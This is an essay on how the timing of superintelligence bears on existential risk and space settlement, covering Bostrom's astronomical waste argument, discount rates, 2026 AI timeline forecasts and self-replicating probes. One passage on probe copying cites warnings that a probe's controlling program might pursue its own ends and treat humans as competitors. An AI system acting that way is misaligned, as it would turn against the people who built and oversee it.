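# How the date of advanced machine intelligence changes the long-run future

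## The question and the ideas it rests on

People who study the long-run future of humanity ask how much depends on when machines come to far exceed human intelligence. For example, humanity might develop such machines in about 30 years, around 2056, or in about 300 years, around 2326. Even if these two histories were otherwise as similar as possible, they would still differ in four ways.

- The settlement of space, if it has to wait for such machines, starts about 270 years later in the slow history.
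- Humanity spends those 270 years exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers whose total risk grows with time (state risk, in the terminology of the field).
- Researchers and governments get 270 more years to learn how to build and control such machines safely.
- Almost nobody alive today lives to see the machines arrive in the slow history, and people with other values and other institutions decide what to do with them.

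Waiting delays settlement and prolongs exposure to danger, but it also allows more time for safety work. The people and values in charge would change too, which could be better or worse depending on whose values one prefers.

### Terms

Superintelligence is machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive work. A superintelligence would outdo the best people at research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. A good chess engine is not a superintelligence, even though no human can beat it, because it can only play chess.

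The transition is the development and deployment of superintelligence. Giving it a single date is a simplification. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, gave one reason in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026. He compared a system that became superintelligent inside a data centre to a brilliant new graduate, who lacks the experience that a chief executive or senior journalist gains over years. Ord guessed that such a system could take from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. A 20-year lag would matter a great deal when choosing between 2030 and 2040, but much less when comparing 30 years with 300.

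An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-run potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe, even if it came to power without bloodshed. The Black Death was not one, because Europe recovered.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people, for example, amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the fast history has a transition in 30 years and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. Its expected value is 80% of the value of a good future. Suppose that in the slow history, 270 more years of safety work cut that risk to 5%, but humanity has a 15% chance of destroying itself in the meantime. Its expected value is 0.85 × 0.95, or about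 81%. If the 15% were 17%, the fast history would come out ahead. Even when only survival counts, the comparison depends on a difference of two percentage points in a quantity that nobody can measure well.

### Whose lives count

Philosophers also disagree about whose lives to include in the sum. On the impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count, including people who will exist only if we act in certain ways. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway count, and creating new people has no weight. If a couple is deciding whether to have a child who would be happy, the child's happiness is a reason to have the child on the impersonal view but not on the person-affecting view, where the couple's own happiness still counts.

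Changing the date of the transition would alter careers, migrations and marriages, and therefore which children people have. After a few generations, hardly anyone would exist in both histories. For a choice on this scale, then, the person-affecting view's concern for "people who will exist anyway" comes close to a concern for people alive now and those born soon.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) granted that each year of delay in settling space leaves an enormous number of worthwhile lives unlived. But he concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put raising the probability that settlement eventually happens before making it happen sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) took the person-affecting stance and was much more favourable to haste. He compared developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient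 who will die without it, and found that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

The two papers are less opposed than they look. In 2003 Bostrom already thought that person-affecting utilitarians should accept only a modified version of his conclusion about safety. In a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had left the impersonal analysis for later work and that other important factors also affect which date would be best overall. He told a critic of the paper that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as the correct one, though it might form part of a more plausible view. Anyone who cites either paper for or against speed should therefore say which moral view they hold.

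### Date, speed and order

Arguments about timing often conflate three questions: when the transition happens, how fast things change during it, and which other technologies arrive before it.

The date of the transition does not determine its speed, so an early transition could take decades and a late one a few months. Metaculus, an online platform that pools its users' predictions, has separate questions for the two. Its forecasters' median estimate of the time between a first, weak form of general AI and the first superintelligence is 28 months, and the middle half of the distribution runs from about 8 months to nearly 10 years. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, also models date and speed separately. In August 2026 the group moved its forecast dates slightly earlier. In the same update it began to account for the time a training run takes, which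 made very rapid progress after the first milestone less likely in its model.

Leading AI researchers disagree about how fast AI will advance. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that AI systems might come to improve themselves recursively, with each generation helping to build a better one, but they disagreed about when. Those in universities doubted explosive growth more than those in the leading companies did. The speed of the transition also matters for safety, because one that takes ten years leaves time to notice and correct mistakes.

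The order in which technologies arrive is easier to overlook. Suppose that cheap tools for engineering pathogens arrive in 2080. If superintelligence came in 2056 and went well, it could help build defences against them. If it comes in 2326, humanity has to survive those tools for almost 250 years without it. Two delays of equal length can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, because a delay's effect on the order depends on how widely it applies. A general slowdown of science postpones the pathogen tools along with superintelligence, whereas a slowdown confined to AI lets the tools come first.

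### Forecasts in late 2026

Three sets of forecasts give a fair picture of the range of opinion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's figures, published on 10 November. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents an April and May survey of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. The Metaculus figures, from late October, combine forecasts from about 1,900 people. Each group has its own definition of what it is forecasting.

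| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, on the same condition |
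| Metaculus | General AI: one unified system that passes a set of tests, among them a two-hour adversarial Turing test | November 2030 (middle half: March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (middle half: 2039 to 2065), if it comes before 2100 |

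Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differences in definition. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company, unknown to the public and extremely expensive. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to consider a product on sale under a cost ceiling, and predict the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that it existed. The AI Futures Project also forecasts how soon a milestone could come if development went as fast as the technology allows, an assumption that the panel and the Metaculus forecasters did not make.

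The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI on this definition arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance is roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds fall somewhere in the later 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it treats the medians of a whole panel as one person's beliefs. On this reading, a transition in 30 years would be close to the panel's central expectation but later than Metaculus or the AI Futures Project expects.

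Forecasts have changed quickly within the year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, moved his forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder arrives when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November the whole team expected one in 2027. The main cause was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Even under the group's most aggressive model in August, the chance of AI having so large an effect by November was less than 4%.

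That is a large revision to base mainly on one report. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the revision went in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Other forecasters have moved the same way. Inc. Russia reported in November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The Metaculus median for general AI was July 2032 in August 2025 and is now about 20 months earlier.

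The record of past forecasts gives some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little, especially the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions). For example, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

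However, benchmarks may overstate AI's progress at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The tasks that AI completes there are much shorter than benchmark trends imply, and at OpenAI their length grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Naam's evidence is compatible with Todd's, since forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks even if benchmarks overstate progress at work, but neither establishes how long the last stage of progress will take.

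Individual forecasters are also very unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In July, for example, Ord gave 2038 as his median for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science, but in the same conversation he declined to rule out its arrival within nine months.

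### What a wait of centuries would involve

Hardly anyone now gives a date centuries away as a central estimate. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) gave a 1.4% probability to dates after 2199. The slow history's transition comes more than a century after 2199. The 1.4% is weak evidence about dates that far away, since no forecaster will be alive to get credit for being right.

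Surveys of researchers include some later dates, but these depend heavily on how the question is worded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the latest survey by the research group AI Impacts, which analysed answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 as the date when it would be possible to automate every occupation. These answers are hard to reconcile, since a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. The gap was even wider in the 2023 survey, at more than 69 years according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Even 2098 is much nearer to the fast history than to the slow one.

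A wait of 300 years would therefore need a special cause, and there are three obvious candidates. First, governments might ban superintelligence and keep the ban in force. Ord argues that a moratorium, which would last until society decided to lift it, is better than a pause that ends by default. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that no such ban happens, so its dates are not evidence against one. Second, a nuclear war or a pandemic could destroy the industry that makes advanced chips and much of the society that would have to rebuild it. Third, building superintelligence might be far harder than it looks. Ord thinks further progress may need rare creative ideas of a kind that current models have not shown they can produce, and nobody knows how long people would take to come up with them.

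The comparison between 30 years and 300 depends on what causes the delay, because any real cause would change other things too. A collapse would begin the extra 270 years with a catastrophe, and the survivors might do no safety research for generations. A ban lasting three centuries would require institutions far more durable than any arms-control treaty so far, and those institutions would probably also affect the other dangers and whose values prevailed at the end. Unexpected difficulty would affect the comparison least, but for most of the wait safety researchers would not know what kind of machine they were trying to make safe.

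## The argument that every year of delay wastes future lives

Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021) estimates that the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as sustains all life on Earth. Nearly all of that energy escapes into empty space, as does the light of every other known star. An advanced civilisation could use the resources of space to support worthwhile lives. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is named after the value lost while those resources go unused before settlement begins.

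The argument runs as follows.

1. An advanced civilisation could settle nearby galaxies and use their stars to support an enormous number of people, biological or digital.
2. Those people would have lives worth living.
3. Creating people with such lives is good, and the value of their lives adds up.
4. A life has the same value whenever someone lives it.
5. Therefore each year of delay in settling space loses an enormous amount of value.
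6. People today can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years.
7. An existential catastrophe would lose all or most of the value of those billions of years.
8. Therefore reducing existential risk matters far more than settling space sooner.

Bostrom concluded from the arithmetic that the fastest possible technological progress should not be the goal, even though the argument up to step 5 seems to favour it.

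### Counting the lives

Bostrom confined his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed it contained about 10^13 stars. He borrowed an estimate from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury that a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could use each star to power 10^42 computer operations a second. He put the processing power of a human brain at 10^17 operations a second or less, and assumed that simulating the brain's surroundings would require little extra computing power.

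- 10^13 stars × 10^42 operations a second = 10^55 operations a second
- 10^55 ÷ 10^17 operations a second for each mind = 10^38 minds at once

If 10^38 minds could exist at once and each lived about a century, each century of delay would lose about 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay would lose roughly 3 × 10^28 lives. Bostrom rounded this up to 10^29.

Some readers will doubt that a simulated mind is a person, so Bostrom also made an estimate that counts only biological humans. He supposed that an average star could sustain 10^10 of them, slightly more than now live on Earth. The supercluster could then hold 10^23 people at once, and each second of delay would lose about 30 trillion (3 × 10^13) lives. That is some 300 times the number of people who have ever lived, which Newberry gives as around 100 billion.

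Bostrom wanted these to be low estimates. He passed over a much higher one, of at least 10^46 lives per century, because it required assuming that people could have put all the energy now degrading in the supercluster to productive use, and no known technology comes close to doing that. He wrote that the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge.

### Why safety comes before speed

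Suppose that a fully settled supercluster produces value v each year for T years, and that humanity has a probability p of getting that far. The expected value of the future is then p × v × T. A delay of d years reduces it to p × v × (T − d), if the stars burn out on the same date either way. Now suppose that humanity uses the delay to raise its chance of survival from p to p + Δ. The delay is worth accepting if

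(p + Δ) × (T − d) > p × T, which means d < T × Δ ÷ (p + Δ).

If T is one billion years and Δ is one percentage point, the longest acceptable delay is at least 10 million years, because p + Δ cannot be more than 1. Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years comes from this calculation. If humanity's chance of survival started at 50%, the longest acceptable delay would be nearly 20 million years.

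The value produced each year, v, cancels out of the formula. The exchange rate is the same whether the supercluster could hold 10^38 minds or 10^23, because a larger population makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion. The exchange rate does depend on T, the length of the settled future. Newberry's estimates range from about a million years for humanity's natural lifespan on Earth to 2.5 billion for a civilisation that settles the Solar System and 2.5 trillion for one that settles the Milky Way.

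| Length of the settled future | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk | Rise in the chance of survival that makes up for a 270-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000 years | 270 years | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 1 in 3,700 |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1 in 3.7 million |
| 2.5 billion years | 25 million years | 1 in 9 million |
| 2.5 trillion years | 25 billion years | 1 in 9 billion |

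The table assumes that survival was nearly certain to begin with. If it was less certain, a smaller gain would make up for the same delay, and longer delays would be acceptable. The table also counts every year of the settled future equally, which is a rough assumption over trillions of years because the brightest stars burn out first.

Bostrom overstated the result slightly when he wrote that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its date. If the settled future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses as much expected value as a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, so a smaller change in risk would not outweigh it. But hardly any policy that moved the transition by 270 years could change the chance of survival by less than 270 in a billion.

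The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, which draws on a 2013 post by Paul Christiano, reaches a similar result with a different argument. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so ageing and expansion probably destroy no more than about one part in 10 billion of its potential each year. Over a decade, that is about a billionth. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much. The age of the universe gives only a rough estimate of the yearly loss, and measurements of how many galaxies move out of reach can improve it.

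None of this shows that waiting is better, because the dangers that build up during a delay may outweigh the benefit of the safety work done in that time. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom summed up the earlier result with a similar condition, writing that very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

### Two losses under one name

Many writers now use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction. The EA Forum's entry on the term gives several examples, including Carl Shulman's 2012 reference to the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity. Bostrom defined the term as the loss from delay, which is far smaller. On his figures, a century of delay loses 10^38 digital lives, while extinction loses all 10^45 that the supercluster could support in a billion years.

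Bostrom's later and better-known totals also measure the loss from extinction. Newberry reports that in 2014 Bostrom estimated humanity could create at least 10^35 biological lives over the whole future, or 10^58 if digital people are possible. Quoting 10^58 lives as the loss from a slow transition confuses settling space late with never settling it. The confusion matters because the loss from delay is a reason to favour speed, while the loss from extinction is a reason to favour safety. The EA Forum's entry suggests the term "astronomical stakes" for the loss from extinction, which leaves "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay.

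### Would these be people, with lives worth living?

Bostrom's larger estimate counts digital minds as people. As the EA Forum's entry points out, this assumes that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised and not on what it is made of. The philosopher John Searle, the best-known opponent of that assumption, argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm gets nobody wet, and that a simulated mind likewise need not think or feel anything. Defenders reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that thinking may be more like calculation than like a rainstorm.

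Newberry thinks the probability of digital people is non-negligible but somewhat lower than that of general AI, since a capable machine might not be a person in the moral sense. If digital people are impossible, the waste falls by a factor of 10^15, to Bostrom's estimate of 30 trillion biological lives per second of delay. A given reduction in risk would still justify the same length of delay.

The argument also assumes that the resources are going to waste. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the *Bayesian Investor Blog*, observed that Bostrom's conclusion would fail if other intelligent life already occupied most of the universe, but he found no plausible argument for giving that a high enough probability. Bostrom had partly guarded against the problem by counting only one supercluster, noting that it is less certain for larger regions that no other civilisation will get there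 first.

The argument also assumes that the future lives would be good, which is harder to settle. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, meaning one that is easy to accept, because most people think that even present lives are typically worthwhile, and because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life. But a society that can provide good conditions may still not do so. Rich countries could afford to give all their farmed animals decent lives, yet many of those animals live badly. People also flourish only under certain conditions, and new technology may change those conditions faster than anyone learns to manage the effects.

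If the average future life were bad, every conclusion would reverse, because delaying space settlement or never achieving it would spare people from suffering. Uncertainty about whether future lives would be good has a milder effect. If a settled future has a 75% chance of containing good lives and a 25% chance of containing equally bad ones, its expected value is half that of a future certain to be good. This halves the astronomical waste from delay but doesn't change how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in extinction risk.

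But a future full of misery would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have lost its potential for good. Making such a future less likely therefore counts as reducing existential risk, and doubts about the quality of future lives make this work more important than speed. Bostrom later made a similar point in a passage that *How big is the cosmic endowment?* reproduces. He pictures the happiness of each future life as a teardrop of joy, and adds that it is very important to make sure the tears really are joyful.

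### Does their value add up?

Bostrom assumes that one person's happiness does not count for less because many other happy people exist. Derek Parfit raised the classic objection to adding up welfare in this way. If value simply adds up, then for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many philosophers take it as evidence that simple addition is wrong.

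Bostrom's estimates assume that future people have experiences much like those of people today, not barely tolerable lives. He also argued that the waste is enormous even if only a significant part of a future's value adds up across lives. Some of the value might come from diversity, for instance, which grows more slowly than the population. Nick Beckstead went further in *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, arguing by analogy with conservation work that the importance of shaping the long-term future grows roughly in proportion to the expected number of people in it. He granted that the other assumptions behind the astronomical waste argument are debatable.

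Suppose instead that value grows only with the square root of the number of lives. Losing 1% of all future lives then loses about 0.5% of the value, whereas extinction still loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 20 million years, twice Bostrom's figure. So if each additional life adds less value than the one before, delay matters even less compared with extinction. But this assumption also weakens the claim that the distant future outweighs everything else. If a long and happy future on Earth already has nearly as much value as any future could have, settling the supercluster adds little, and people today have much less reason to make sacrifices for it.

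Average utilitarians, who want the highest average well-being, reject adding up the value of future lives. In their view, a delay loses nothing of value unless the people who never live because of it would have been happier than average.

### Is it good to create them?

On the person-affecting view, creating happy people is not good in itself. Supporters of this view could object that Bostrom's phrase "lives lost" is persuasive because it brings real deaths to mind, since hardly anyone mourns people who were never conceived. If creating happy people is not good in itself, the waste from delay disappears, as does most of the loss from extinction. Effects on existing people remain, and Bostrom allowed that some of them might live to enjoy a settled universe.

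Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, offered a partial reply. He started from Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Beckstead proposed looking more broadly at how actions change humanity's path of development. He pointed out that astronomical waste can mean a lower quality of life as well as a smaller population. Someone who sees no value in adding happy people may still think it matters whether the people of the year one million live well or badly.

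This reply does not work against a strict person-affecting view, because hardly any of those people would exist in both histories, but it does work against the more moderate view that there is no need to create people but whoever comes into existence should live well. On the moderate view, there is little reason to hurry, since settling space earlier mainly adds people, while a lasting improvement in how people live still matters a great deal. For someone who values additional lives, the formula implies that a permanent 1% rise in v is worth about as much as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of survival when survival is already nearly certain, or as avoiding 10 million years of delay.

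### Does a later life count for less?

Economists use the term "pure time preference" for counting a benefit less merely because it comes later. At a constant rate of 1% a year, a life in 100 years has 37% of the weight of a life today. A life in 10,000 years has a weight of about 4 × 10^-44, so even 10^38 lives at that date would count for less than one life now. The Virgo Supercluster is more than 100 million light-years across, so spacecraft could settle only a tiny part of it in 10,000 years. Bostrom wrote that his argument could accommodate "some degree" of discounting, but it fails at rates far below 1% a year.

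Discounting also drastically changes how much delay a reduction in risk is worth. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay takes about 1% off the value of the settled future, so one percentage point less risk is worth roughly one year of delay. A delay of 270 years takes off 93%. To make up for that, the slow history would have to make survival about 15 times as likely, which is impossible if the fast history already gives more than a 7% chance of survival. Discounting is the only departure from the argument's premises that can put speed ahead of safety for someone who still cares about future people. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years holds only if the discount rate is well under a billionth a year. *The discount rate is not zero* notes that a continuing risk of extinction would have a similar effect to discounting, because it shortens the expected future.

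Most philosophers who have written on the question think that the right rate of pure time preference is zero. They argue that the date of a person's life is as irrelevant to its importance as the person's race or sex. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the opposite view with the example of someone in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One missile will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in 70 years. Lloyd reports that many people think the person should stop the first missile. He thinks that closeness in time, like friendship or shared nationality, gives people stronger duties to those who are near.

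The survey evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, which Lloyd discusses, the median respondent thought that saving 324 lives in a century was as good as saving 100 this year, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Yet 64% said that a death from pollution a century from now is as bad as one next year. Lloyd thinks both answers fit his view, because it concerns what people ought to do, not how bad an outcome is. But by the same reasoning, a utilitarian who accepts that a later death is equally bad has no reason to change Bostrom's sum.

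In *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, Mogensen offers a different reason for discounting, which is that each generation may favor its closer descendants, much as parents favor their children. He finds several limitations in this reasoning but argues that they largely do not apply when the global community decides collectively. The choice of when to make the transition could be such a decision.

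Even Lloyd does not accept a constant discount rate. He points out that at any constant rate, saving a billion people at some future date would matter less than saving one person today, which he finds extremely implausible. He therefore argues that the weight given to future people should fall towards a minimum above zero, because everyone has some duty to strangers, however far away in time they live. If that minimum is 1% of the weight given to people today and the settled future lasts a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is still worth a delay of at least 100,000 years.

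## Whether machine intelligence sets the date of space settlement

Bostrom weighed existential risk against the date when space settlement begins, but the event people might speed up or slow down is the transition to superintelligence. Delaying the transition by a year delays settlement by a year only if settlement has to wait for superintelligence and then follows it at a fixed interval. People who expect this usually imagine a chain of events like the following.

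1. Machine researchers speed up science and engineering.
2. They design factories that can build copies of themselves from rock and sunlight, without human workers.
3. The factories multiply on one planet or in the asteroid belt and turn its matter into solar collectors.
4. The collectors power the launch of small probes that can also copy themselves.
5. The probes settle other stars and galaxies, where they build more collectors and launch more probes.

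*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a population of superhuman AIs would probably develop spacecraft that can travel at nearly the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI replies that many people have studied how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how long such AI would need to build a particular technology.

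### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is the best-known attempt to work out the later links. It rests on two broad assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can perform. The smallest acorn weighs about a gram, yet it can build a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore thought it reasonable to suppose that a 30-gram machine, AI included, could land on an asteroid and copy itself. Their upper limit for the machine's mass was 500 tonnes, taken from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that needed only basic AI but took 500 years to make a copy.

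The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels. They mine the planet, launch the material into space and turn half of it into collectors, which beam power back to the mines. Each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Because more collectors mean faster mining, growth is exponential. The machines finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

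Magnetic guns then fire the probes, so the probes don't have to carry fuel to speed up. They still need fuel to stop, and it accounts for nearly all their weight. The table gives the results for a 30-gram replicator, the part of the probe that lands and copies itself.

| Rocket for stopping | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass | Galaxies targeted | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, using the whole swarm |
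|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| None (the expansion of the universe slows the probe) | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take 754 to 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg call this time insignificant on a cosmic scale, but it is longer than the 270 years separating the fast and slow histories.

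### Dust, braking and copying

Armstrong and Sandberg named rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest parts of their design. Small errors in either have huge effects because the formulas are exponential. If fission rockets were half as efficient as they assumed, a probe travelling at half the speed of light would weigh about 9,600 tonnes at launch instead of 31 (which they rounded up to 35). By their formula, 31 probes travelling at 99% of light speed must be launched toward the farthest galaxies for each one that arrives safely. With ten times as much dangerous dust, that number rises to more than 700 trillion.

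Even a trip to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, could damage a spacecraft. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) found that heavy gas atoms would leave tracks of damage in the surface, and that dust grains would evaporate explosively and leave craters. At speeds close to that of light, a grain would arrive as a droplet of plasma. According to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), no theory yet describes such a collision, and a spacecraft might need a thick, heavy shield. The spacecraft could drop the shield before braking, so the extra mass would increase the energy needed for launch but not the fuel needed for stopping.

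Heat looks more manageable. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculated that a probe shaped like a one-metre cube would stay below the melting point of iron up to about 99.7% of light speed. For heavier probes, he found that the difficulty of stopping usually limits speed before dust does, but he noted recent evidence that space may contain more large grains than standard models allow. Most of these problems affect how far and how fast probes can travel more than when the first ones can leave. Probes at half the speed of light could still reach more than 100 million galaxies, and nearby stars are much easier targets.

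Reliable copying is a separate difficulty. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites the physicist Frank Tipler's warning that a program clever enough to run such a probe might "go into business for itself" and treat humans as competitors. It also cites Chyba's suggestion that probes could evolve to prey on each other. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes would have little chance to evolve between the stars, because they fly straight to their targets and need only two or three generations to reach every star within range. The machines on Mercury would have to copy themselves many more times, although people could watch and repair them.

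Nobody has yet built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Some engineers are still optimistic. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) cites a 2022 paper by Ellery whose title describes self-replicating probes as "imminent". The swarm would also need constant upkeep. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes work by Lacki, who found that the collectors in an abandoned swarm would begin to collide surprisingly soon. Upkeep hardly matters if the launches take six hours, but a civilisation launching 500-tonne replicators might have to maintain its swarm for thousands of years.

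### How fast the factories could multiply

In past industrial booms, each additional machine needed people to run it, so the supply of workers eventually limited output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could remove this limit, first by designing equipment and managing the people who build it, and later by controlling robots.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast production could grow after that. He used US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaced the workers with robots and computer chips, and calculated how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself. He assumed only the production methods of 2017 and AI able to do human work. Output still doubled about once a year, or in well under two years when he included construction times. Growth would start more slowly because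 few suitable robots exist. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

Better technology might allow much faster growth. In part 4 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designed a solar power system whose parts last one year instead of 25 and so need far less material. He found that the system could double in ten days to a month, even with delays for transport and factory construction. He thought robots, vehicles and computer chips might limit growth more, because they need long supply chains. A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, since the highest possible growth rate doesn't determine what people would choose to build.

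Humanity uses about 18 trillion watts, and the swarm made from Mercury would supply about seven trillion times as much, an increase of 43 doublings. Without advanced AI, if energy use kept growing at about its present rate of 2% a year, that increase would take roughly 1,500 years. At one doubling a year, it would take 43 years. Earth would overheat well before the fifteenth doubling, so most of this growth would have to happen in space.

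Yet Binder's AI is not a superintelligence, and Freitas's probe needed only basic AI. Settlement depends most on full automation of physical work, which might come before superintelligence. If governments banned superintelligence but allowed capable robots, factories could start multiplying in space during the ban. Without such a ban, the distinction matters less, since forecasters on Metaculus expect only a few years between general AI and superintelligence.

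### What could still take time

Many economists doubt that AI will bring explosive growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53%, because many tasks are hard for it to learn. It also describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which growth becomes explosive only if automation removes every "weak link", meaning every essential task that remains slow. The paper suggests that the last weak link may be people checking AI's work, which would limit the pace of growth even if machines did the other 99% of the work.

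Acemoglu's estimate covers a decade of limited automation, so it offers little evidence about the years after a transition. The weak-link argument applies more widely, but not every weak link in the economy would hold up settlement. Dismantling Mercury, for example, doesn't require automated babysitting. Binder adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, since everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

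A physical task that machines could never do would be a more serious obstacle. In the model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human labour remains necessary even with unlimited computing power if one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate. Such a task is hard to name, because no known law of physics prevents machines from doing the physical work that people still do.

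Experiments are more likely to cause delay. Suppose that human engineers would need 200 years to develop the probes, including 20 years of test flights that faster thinking cannot shorten. Machines that did everything else a thousand times faster would still need just over 20 years. Some tests cannot be done at all, such as running a probe for a billion years to see whether it would still work on arrival.

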